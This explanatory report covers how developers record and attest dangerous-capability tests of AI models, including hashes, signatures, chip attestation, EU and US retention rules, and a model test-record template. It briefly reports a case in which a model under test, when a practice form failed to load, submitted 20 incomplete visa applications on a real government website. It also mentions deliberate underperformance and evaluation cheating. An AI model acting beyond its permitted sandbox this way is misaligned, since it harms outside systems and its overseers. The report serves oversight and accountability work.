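# Records and attestations showing which AI model was tested and how

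## What a record of a model test has to prove

Large developers usually test a new AI model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several jurisdictions now require these tests by law, and the results help determine which safeguards the model needs. A record of such a test is the set of files that lets someone else check later what the developer did. It contains the settings, the logs, the scores, and some proof of which model produced them. An attestation is a signed statement that the files, or claims based on them, are true.

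In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a test of 200 hacking tasks five times on a saved copy of its new model, labelled checkpoint A. The model solves 62, 58, 65, 60 and 55 tasks, a mean of 60, or 30%. The developer's own safety rule requires extra safeguards at a score of 27% (54 tasks) or more, so the rule applies. The developer keeps a log of all 1,000 attempts. It also continues training the model and three weeks later releases the result, checkpoint B. Two years later, an auditor asks whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested.

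Strictly, the answer is no, because B is not A. This doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. Three weeks of further training may have changed the hacking score a great deal or hardly at all, and the developer may have checked. But the auditor can start to investigate this only if the files make clear that there were two checkpoints and that the 30% result belongs to A. If the only remaining record is a product name and a percentage, the auditor will not notice the discrepancy.

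The auditor depends on the developer's files because the developer ran the test, as is usual. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, found the industry opaque on matters including testing before release, and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, follows that approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. But regulators normally see a summary that the company wrote. Verifying the company's claims requires the underlying material, and there is no settled way of keeping it. Early in 2026, *Towards Best Practices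 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Four questions for the auditor

The auditor in the example needs the record to settle four things:

1. Which model did the developer test?
2. Under what conditions?
3. Are all the runs there?
4. Who vouches for the record, and since when has it existed in this form?

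*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) separates two assertions in a claim that a model has some property. The first is that somebody evaluated a certain system and found the property there, and the second is that the system people later meet under the same name is that system. A faultless test can support the first assertion without supporting the second. The paper calls a claim "unbound" when nobody can trace the name back to the system behind the result, even if the claim is true of some system.

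Test conditions matter because the same checkpoint can produce very different scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) divides producing a result into four stages: fixing the model, prompts and data; running the model; scoring its answers; and reviewing what the score supports. A fault at any stage can alter the reported score without any change to the checkpoint. Suppose the developer had halved the amount of text the model could write on each hacking task. The model might then have solved 50 tasks and fallen below the 27% line without being any less capable. Safeguards have a similar effect, since a model that refuses to hack will score badly at hacking even if it is able to do it. This is one reason why *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced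 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

A record also has to show that no runs are missing. The five scores range from 55 to 65 although nothing changed between the runs, because a language model's answers are partly random. If later scores vary as much, a run should score 53 or lower about once in twenty-odd attempts. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could repeat the test until it got such a score, keep that run and delete the rest. The remaining log would be genuine, correctly scored and from the right model, but the record would omit the other runs. Honest developers discard runs too, usually because the software crashed or someone was still fixing it. The network's guide therefore recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that later readers can tell which runs were false starts and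 which were discarded because the result was inconvenient.

Finally, the record has to prove who vouched for it and when, because a company can easily edit its own files or backdate a log. That person must have vouched for the record while its contents could still embarrass them. The release of a model needs similar proof. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking each deployment to the approved version of the model, the decision to go live, and the authority for that decision.

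### Why a product name settles so little

The "model" a customer uses is a system of several parts. At its core are the weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The provider adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the customer types. It may also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Safety filters, which are often smaller models, inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Serving software loads the weights onto chips, sets the numerical precision and how long the model may reason, and decides which machines handle which requests. Ristea and Mavroudis note that providers revise all of these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the model's public name.

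So product names don't map one-to-one onto weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. A hacking score from Mythos would be a poor guide to what the public can do with Fable, though the weights are identical. One product can also use more than one model. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, it had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some sensitive topics. These safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they were aimed at the subjects that a dangerous-capability test covers.

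Some model names are aliases for specific models. A request to OpenAI's service for "gpt-5.6" goes to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and OpenAI can redirect the alias at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tracked DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months, during which the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

A product can also change while the model does not. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the service that runs the models for outside developers. These included a lower default for how hard the model reasons and a new instruction in the system prompt to keep its text short. Anthropic's usual evaluations had shown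 no harm from that instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set showed that it lowered the scores of two different models by 3%. That is a small drop, but in the invented example the mean score is also three percentage points from the safety line.

A test record can give a dated model name, which providers offer to customers who want a fixed version. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how fixed these versions are, using OpenAI's older interface, which returns a short code with each answer that is meant to identify the configuration that produced it. For two months they sent the same request to six model names, four of them dated, and collected 11,600 codes for each. The steadiest name, a dated one, still returned 37 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code depends on, so much of this variation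 may come only from traffic moving between machines. The variation does not prove that anyone altered the weights, but it means the code cannot be used to show that nothing changed.

An outside auditor has little evidence to work with. According to *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model a coding service really uses, the provider controls the weights, system prompt, reasoning mode and numerical format, while the auditor controls the questions and sees what any customer would see. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results. Only one, Anthropic, names the exact version it evaluated, and they count even that as partial. None of the nine gives an outsider a way to confirm that the model answering today is the one in the safety document. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) had already listed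 this as an unsolved problem. An auditor with access to the company's files can do better, provided that the company kept the right ones.

### Checkpoints, harnesses and transcripts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Developers save many of them, partly so they can resume training after a crash, so "the model we tested in March" may refer to any of dozens of slightly different files. A and B in the example are two checkpoints from the same training run.

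The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, collects its answers and scores them. It matters as much to an auditor as the model does, because a faulty scoring rule can mark a success as a failure. The test configuration is everything besides the weights that affects the result, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts.

A transcript is the full log of what the model was given, what it wrote and what its tools returned during one attempt. Even a complete transcript may not show whether the model succeeded. In its engineering advice on testing agents, Anthropic gives the example of a model that says it has booked a flight, which has to be confirmed by checking the airline's database for a reservation. Similarly, a model's claim to have broken in during a hacking test needs to be checked. The scores, and whatever the harness inspected to award them,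 therefore need to be kept with the transcripts. Configuration, transcripts, scores and the identity of the model together form the evaluation record. The international network warns that logs may later be impossible to interpret without the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code.

### Hashes and signatures

None of this helps if someone can swap a file unnoticed. The standard protection is a hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a file and that in practice changes whenever the file does. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one. Even a file of model weights that fills several hard drives has a hash of only 64 characters. Since nobody can work backwards from the hash to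 the weights, a developer can give it to a regulator without revealing the model.

If the developer recorded the hash of checkpoint A on the day of the test, an auditor can recalculate it from the stored file two years later. A match means that the file is identical, bit for bit. A mismatch shows that the file is different, but not how much the model has changed. B's hash would look nothing like A's whether the three extra weeks of training had changed the model greatly or barely at all, and storing A's weights at a lower numerical precision would also change the hash. Of the nine providers and seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only the host Replicate both identifies each model version it serves by a hash and keeps old versions available.

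A hash does not show who produced a record, and anyone who alters the file can calculate a new hash. A digital signature links the record to a signer, who holds a secret number called the private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a record, the signer's computer calculates the record's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that someone signed the record with the matching private key and that the record has not changed since. A signature does not prove that the contents are true, and a thief who steals the key can sign as well as its owner. It also does not prove when the record was signed, because the signer can enter any date in the file.

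### Two meanings of attestation

The word "attestation" has two quite different uses here, and a company could satisfy a demand for the one while offering the other.

To lawyers and accountants, an attestation is a statement by a person. In an officer attestation, a named and responsible member of the company signs to say that a record, or a claim of compliance, is true. The statement can cover nearly anything a person can know, such as that the five runs were the only ones, that nobody tuned the model to do badly, or that the company followed its own rule. It carries weight because the signatory faces consequences if it turns out to be false. But the officer rarely has first-hand knowledge. Nobody can recognise checkpoint A by looking at its billions of numbers, so the officer is repeating what engineers reported on that point.

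In computer engineering, an attestation is a report signed by a chip. Some processors contain a secure enclave, a part sealed off from the machine's owner. When software and data load into it, the hardware calculates their hashes and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expected, which is why engineers call this remote attestation. Reuel and colleagues describe how an audit might use it. The developer would load the whole system, including its filters, into enclaves, where the auditor would examine it. The enclaves would then issue a certificate identifying the audited system, which would go into a public register. Later, a customer could request a certificate with each answer and check that it matches the registered one. They also note difficulties, including the computing overhead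 and the possibility that commercial systems may change more often than anyone audits them.

A chip's report is better evidence than the officer's word of which weights the machine loaded, but it covers little else. It doesn't record runs on other machines, so it cannot show that the five runs were the only ones, and its signature is just as valid for a badly designed test as for a good one. Readers must also still trust a company. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the scheme assumes the provider set up the enclave correctly, and that it gives no protection against a provider who controls the attestation machinery from end to end. In the invented example, enclaves could have produced one report with A's hash on the day of the test and another with B's hash on the day of release. Someone at the company still had to judge whether B needed its own test, and sign that judgement.

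## What the law requires developers to keep

European and American laws both require large AI developers to report on their dangerous-capability tests, but they differ in how much of the supporting evidence developers must keep. This difference matters because a right to inspect files is useless if the company has lawfully deleted them.

### The European Union

The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and puts heavier duties on the most capable ones, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". A model is in that class by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 53 requires providers to draw up technical documentation, including the model's evaluation results, and keep it up to date. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

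For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the documentation to describe in detail how the provider evaluated the model and the results.

None of these provisions sets a retention period for the provider. Under Article 54 of the Act, however, a provider based outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it, and the representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This covers American and Chinese developers, but not a French one such as Mistral.

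The other periods come from the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help providers meet the Act's requirements. The Code is voluntary. Providers can show compliance by other means, and Meta declined to sign, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four things that signatories must document and retain for at least ten years after the model goes on the market: detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, of how it fits into larger AI systems, of the evaluations and their results, and of the safety measures. Under the same measure, 10.1, signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods. The ten-year rule appears before this requirement and doesn't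 clearly extend to it, but the overview describes the rule as covering records of safety and risk management in general, so a cautious developer would keep the records of decisions and reasons for ten years too.

Under Measure 9.4 of the Code, signatories keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

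A second chapter covers basic facts about the model, such as its name, version, release date and training method. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update this documentation as the model changes and to keep earlier versions until ten years after release. It also requires them to answer the AI Office's requests with the most up-to-date information, so an auditor investigating checkpoint A two years later would have to ask for the old version specifically. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must retain the documentation as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers a corrupted disk or a careless edit better than it covers an employee who deliberately changes a number.

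#### Descriptions and transcripts

A description of a test contains much less information than its log. A document stating that checkpoint A attempted 200 hacking tasks five times, with the settings, the scoring method and the five results, would satisfy much of Measure 10.1. The measure does not mention the 1,000 transcripts that the test would produce.

Another part of the Code requires signatories to submit some of them. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report. The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, so five random samples would include no successful attempt about one time in six. The AI Office can then ask for a sufficiently large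 number of further samples, which a signatory that had deleted its transcripts could not supply. The Code therefore gives developers a good reason to keep their logs, but sets no date after which they can stop.

The Model Report also helps establish when a record took its present form. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and receives each update within five business days. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. If a company later rewrote its own copy, it would still have to explain how that copy differed from the AI Office's.

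The Code does not require anyone to keep the weights of a tested checkpoint. It almost implies that developers will delete some, since its security measures apply to a model until the weights are publicly available or the developer has securely deleted them.

The Code asks for evaluations to be reproducible, and suggests that a signatory could show this by securely giving the AI Office enough of the test data, code and documentation. Peer review or a successful reproduction by someone else may serve instead. The Code sets no retention period for the test data and code themselves.

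#### Powers since August 2026

The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until a year later. Providers of models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system and notes that a provider can be fined for not answering or for giving incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows it to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and to request access to the model, including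 its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted by the European Commission in July 2026, allows evaluators' access to include the model's weights and the machines that host it, and to extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

These powers are strong, but they apply only to what still exists. Suppose the developer in the example had deleted A and kept B. The Commission could run the 200 tasks on B, but it could not rerun them on A to check whether the original 30% was right.

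### New York's test-record clause

For about three months, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further than any law now in force in the United States. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* dates the act to 19 December 2025. As signed, it required large developers to record the specific tests they had used to assess a model, and the results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

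Replication is a demanding standard, and it is convenient for lawmakers because they don't have to guess which settings will matter. An outsider trying to repeat the hacking test would need the 200 tasks, the harness, the prompts, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and would immediately notice if the record left any of them out.

Even so, the clause would not have preserved everything the auditor in the example wants. It covered the procedure but not the weights, so an outsider could repeat the test on checkpoint A only if the developer had chosen to keep A. The "test results" also may not have included all 1,000 transcripts, since a developer might have argued that the five scores were the results.

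New York dropped the RAISE Act's test-record duty before it became established practice. Governors there often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass an agreed rewrite, known as a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, and in March 2026 the amendment, bill A9449, replaced the text.

The amended RAISE Act looks much more like California's law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The main differences include registration, for which New York requires developers to file corporate information, and the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that developers must publish a safety framework describing how they use outside assessors, but that the act does not require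 them to use any. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because it follows California's law so closely, it probably includes the same rule on redacted material, but that rule protects something quite different from a test record.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

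The law's retention rule requires a developer that redacts these documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

This rule applies only to information that the developer included in the report and then redacted. If the developer blacked out the 30% score, it must keep the score for five years, but if it never included the score, it has no such duty. The rule probably won't preserve the transcripts, because a developer is unlikely to put 1,000 logs of attempted break-ins into a public report and then black them all out.

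The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) has the same five-year rule for redacted material and adds a compulsory audit. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, each of these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

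The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It is not obvious which model this means, because the audit covers the company's compliance in general. If it means any of the developer's frontier models, a company that always has one on the market must keep every audit report indefinitely. If it means one particular model, the Illinois period outlasts the EU's ten years only when that model is deployed for more than five years, because the EU period starts at release and the final five years in Illinois start at withdrawal.

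Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Any unredacted versions or auditor's working papers that the state holds are exempt from public-records requests.

The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But it also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require that the review take place on the developer's premises. If the auditor reads all 1,000 transcripts there in 2028 and the developer deletes them in 2029, the audit report might be the only remaining trace of them.

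The audit report must describe the audit's methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed", which could mean an exact inventory or one vague paragraph. The report would be a better record if it included the hash of checkpoint A, the number of transcripts and a hash of the complete log. These would take up only a few lines and reveal no trade secrets, but the act does not require them.

Illinois also requires the published summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily. Software could then compare a developer's claims about successive models, or flag a score that changed without explanation. But the duty applies only to the summary. If the test transcripts are gone, nobody can check a score against them, whatever format the summary is in.

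California's legislature also passed two bills on outside checkers in August 2026, and the governor signed them in September. AB 1405 covers AI auditors, and SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify developers' safety work. Any records these checkers keep could give investigators a second source of evidence. Developers would still need a duty to keep their own records, because a checker can only keep what the developer was willing to show it and let it copy.

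### How much raw evidence survives

American law thus mostly requires developers to keep reports, including the parts withheld from the public. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reasonably describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three expressly requires developers to keep test transcripts, the harness used to run a test or the tested model's weights.

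One of the indirect pressures to keep records could be quite strong, because large developers in California and Illinois must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promises to keep all evaluation logs for five years, a developer that deletes them after one year breaks the law. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can leave the promise out, or remove it later as long as it publishes the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

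The annual Illinois audit should also give companies a reason to keep at least a year's files in order, since a company that can't support its published results may get an embarrassing report. But the auditor judges compliance with the act, which doesn't require companies to keep transcripts. The state laws also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an honest developer will want to keep evidence in case someone challenges its claims, though a dishonest one may prefer to have none.

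A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require annual audits of large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to undergo assessments by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessments would cover whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and whether it followed its own framework.

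Section 5(l) of the bill provides for keeping the assessment report and its supporting materials for five years. "Supporting materials" is the most promising phrase in any current American text because it might cover the transcripts, if the assessor relied on them. But if the assessor received only a slide deck summarising the transcripts, it might cover just the slide deck. The phrase is even less likely to cover the checkpoint, since an assessor who only read about a test did not use the weights.

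The bill was still pending in December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would override state law in three areas but leave states free to regulate how companies deploy AI. Illinois has prepared for a federal regime by letting developers comply through a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent on incident reporting and audits. Federal law might therefore replace a state's rule on records with a weaker or a stronger one.

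### Missing evidence after an incident

The lack of a duty to keep raw evidence would matter most after an incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

Under the Illinois act, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report must give the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to file a fuller one. A short report may be sensible as a first notice, when the company is still working out what went wrong. However, the section on incidents does not require the developer to preserve the model, its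 logs or the records of earlier tests.

The EU's Code requires much more. Signatories must record the chain of events in an incident, the model involved and the material showing its involvement. They must also analyse the root cause, describing the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. A first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-year retention period covers all the information gathered in doing this.

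Samwald and colleagues also explain why a duty that begins only once an incident occurs comes too late. The relevant information is often scattered, and some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. The Code therefore calls for signatories to set up ways of tracking information beforehand, but old test logs may still be lost. If criminals broke into a hospital using checkpoint B two years after its release, investigators would want to know whether A had shown the same technique during testing. The answer could be in one of the 1,000 transcripts, which nobody would have had reason to link to an incident until then.

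Tests can themselves cause incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The test transcripts would be the best evidence of what the model was trying to do, and by October the oldest were about five months old.

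No state law would clearly have protected those transcripts. The event does not obviously fit the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and did not involve the model deceiving its developer to escape control. LawAI finds it far from clear that a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, triggered reporting under any of the three state laws. If an event doesn't count as an incident, the company doesn't have to file even the short statement.

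After the visa episode, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and began designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

General litigation law fills part of the gap LaRoche describes. A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation usually has to stop deleting relevant material. That duty doesn't cover files the company deleted in the ordinary course of business before then, which probably include transcripts of routine tests.

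### The case against detailed duties

One reason legislators have stopped short of requiring complete test records is cost. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, listed California's SB 53 and New York's S6953 among bills that could stifle innovation and place a significant compliance burden on developers and users. S6953 was the version of the RAISE Act that contained the test-record clause. The association was objecting to broad and complex bills in general, and did not single out record-keeping.

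Storage is a small part of that cost. Keeping a ten-terabyte checkpoint for ten years would cost around $24,000 at about two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage. A thousand text transcripts would add almost nothing. These sums are trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, though they grow if it has to keep dozens of checkpoints from every training run.

The more serious expense is keeping the material usable and safe. Old test code may need old versions of other software, and a hacking test may depend on a simulated network that someone has to maintain. The weights remain worth stealing even after the developer withdraws the product, and the Code requires the developer to protect an old checkpoint to the required standard until it deletes the checkpoint. A law that required developers to keep every tested checkpoint for a decade would leave them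 with a large collection of dangerous models to guard.

Another objection is that testing methods change too fast for the law to prescribe what developers must record. A statute written around multiple-choice tests would have been poorly suited to tests in which a model works for hours with dozens of tools. Samwald and colleagues accept that finding the best methods is an evolving challenge, and they make the required level of detail proportionate to the risk.

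This is a good argument against a fixed list of fields, but a weaker one against New York's original clause, which let developers choose their tests and required only that someone else be able to repeat them. But if a model used the live internet during a test, nobody can recreate exactly the same conditions two years later, however good the record is. A court or regulator would have had to decide how closely the repeated test had to match the original.

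The remaining concerns, trade secrets and public safety, are mainly objections to disclosing transcripts, not to keeping them. A full transcript can reveal how a company gets the best performance from its model. A transcript of a successful hacking test may also contain a working attack, and one from a biology test may contain instructions that nobody should publish. A law can require a company to keep a file without making the company publish it, and Illinois has already worked out how an auditor might read sensitive material without taking a copy. However, someone could still steal a confidential archive, or a court could later order the company to hand it over.

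These objections are strongest for weights, which are bulky, valuable and dangerous to lose, and weakest for hashes, settings and a complete list of runs, which cost almost nothing to store. Legislators could reasonably require developers to keep these small items for a long time and transcripts for a shorter time, with a risk-based rule for weights. None of the regimes below makes that distinction.

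| Regime | Material to keep | Period | Who may see it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Copy of the technical documentation, held by a foreign provider's EU representative | 10 years from release | AI Office and national authorities | In force |
| EU Code, Safety Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of evaluations and results, architecture, integration and safety measures | At least 10 years from release | AI Office on request | Voluntary; the Commission has enforced the underlying Act since August 2026 |
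| EU Code, Safety Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Voluntary, as above |
| EU Code, Transparency Measures 1.1 to 1.3 | Current and earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years from release | AI Office on request; some parts go to companies building on the model | Voluntary, as above |
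| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | Deployment plus 5 years | No longer applicable | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No test-record duty; probably redacted material, as in California | Probably 5 years for redacted material | Published documents are public | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of redacted information | 5 years | No specific inspection right | In force since January 2026 |
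| Illinois, audit report | Unredacted report | Deployment plus 5 years | Public, state agency and attorney general receive redacted copies | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Illinois, redacted material | Unredacted information | 5 years | Independent auditor | Enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, section 5(l) | Assessment report and supporting materials | 5 years | Commerce Department receives the report | Pending bill |

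## What to record about a test

No law now in force lists the settings a developer must record, so the developer in the example has to choose for itself. It should record enough for an outsider to rerun the 200 hacking tasks under the same conditions and find any mistake in the original result. The table shows such a record for checkpoint A, with invented settings. Budgets are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word.

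| Field | Entry for checkpoint A | What the auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint A, with the hash of its weights | Whether the 30% belongs to A, to B or to some other checkpoint |
| Harness | Version 4.2, with the exact state of the code | Whether a fault that engineers found later affected these runs |
| Task set | Version 2.1, all 200 tasks | Whether the developer left out or replaced any tasks |
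| Prompts | Full text, as the model received it | Whether the model had clear instructions and knew the rules |
| Tools | Command line and code editor; internet for installing software only | Whether the model lacked a necessary tool or could look up answers |
| Budget | 150,000 tokens and two hours per attempt | Whether failed attempts simply ran out of room |
| Attempts | Five per task; the score is the mean of the five runs | Whether 30% is an average or a best result |
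| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort | Whether the developer picked settings that weaken the model |
| Safeguards | Filters off; 14 refusals, which count as failures | Whether the model was unable or unwilling |
| Grader | Script 1.3 looks for proof of a break-in on the target machine; no AI judge | Whether the successes were real and one rule applied to all runs |
| Failed and aborted runs | None in the final five; three debugging runs on ten practice tasks, with logs | Whether anyone discarded an inconvenient run |
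| Human interventions | An engineer restarted the practice network between runs 2 and 3 | Whether the model worked alone |
| Results | 62, 58, 65, 60 and 55, with the outcome of every attempt; the grader scored all 1,000 | Which tasks the model solved, and how reliably |
| Decision rule | Extra safeguards at 54 tasks, a line set before the first run | Whether the developer moved the line after seeing the scores |

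### Versions, prompts and people

Version numbers matter most once somebody finds a fault. Suppose an engineer discovers a year later that one release of the harness truncated the target network's long replies. If the record gives the harness version, the developer can check whether checkpoint A's runs used that release. Otherwise, the developer can neither defend nor correct the 30%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a numbering scheme that separates redesigned tests from minor adjustments and bug fixes.

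A record needs a test's version as well as its name, because developers adapt even well-known tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA, but replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but anyone comparing the score with other published ProtocolQA scores would be comparing results from two different tests. Developers also sometimes run only part of a test. In the checkpoint A example, dropping 40 tasks that the model never solved would have raised its score from 30% to 37.5%.

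Prompts are surprisingly hard to reconstruct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions a model sees come partly from the benchmark, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider. A developer should therefore save the assembled prompt as well as the templates.

Internet access is easy to overlook when recording which tools a model had. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted. It has since taken its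 coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install software and visit a list of approved sites.

Recording whether safeguards were on or off is not quite enough, since a model can refuse a task with every filter off. Kirgis and colleagues also describe "soft" refusals, in which the model stops engaging without explanation and the harness records an ordinary failure. Counting refusals shows how much they could have affected the score. If checkpoint A had succeeded in all 14 attempts it refused, its mean would have risen only from 60 tasks to 62.8.

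The sampling settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Even at a temperature of zero, the model's output can still vary slightly, as the international network notes, because the provider's machines process requests in batches. The record should also include who hosted the model and at what numerical precision, since the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

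The developer will usually have tried other settings before the final runs. The network's guide recommends that evaluators list the settings they discarded, with reasons, and do this tuning on separate tasks, keeping perhaps 20–30% of a test for the final measurement. The reported 30% score might be too high if the developer chose its prompts based on A's results on the same 200 tasks. It would be too low if the developer tried ten prompts and reported the weakest result. The auditor could not detect either problem without the list of discarded settings.

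Human help needs its own entry because a transcript may not show it. Restarting the practice network between runs probably changes nothing important, but an engineer who repairs it during an attack or types a hint has taken part in the test.

### How far one setting can move a score

Checkpoint A's margin of six tasks over the safety line is narrow compared with what a change of settings can do.

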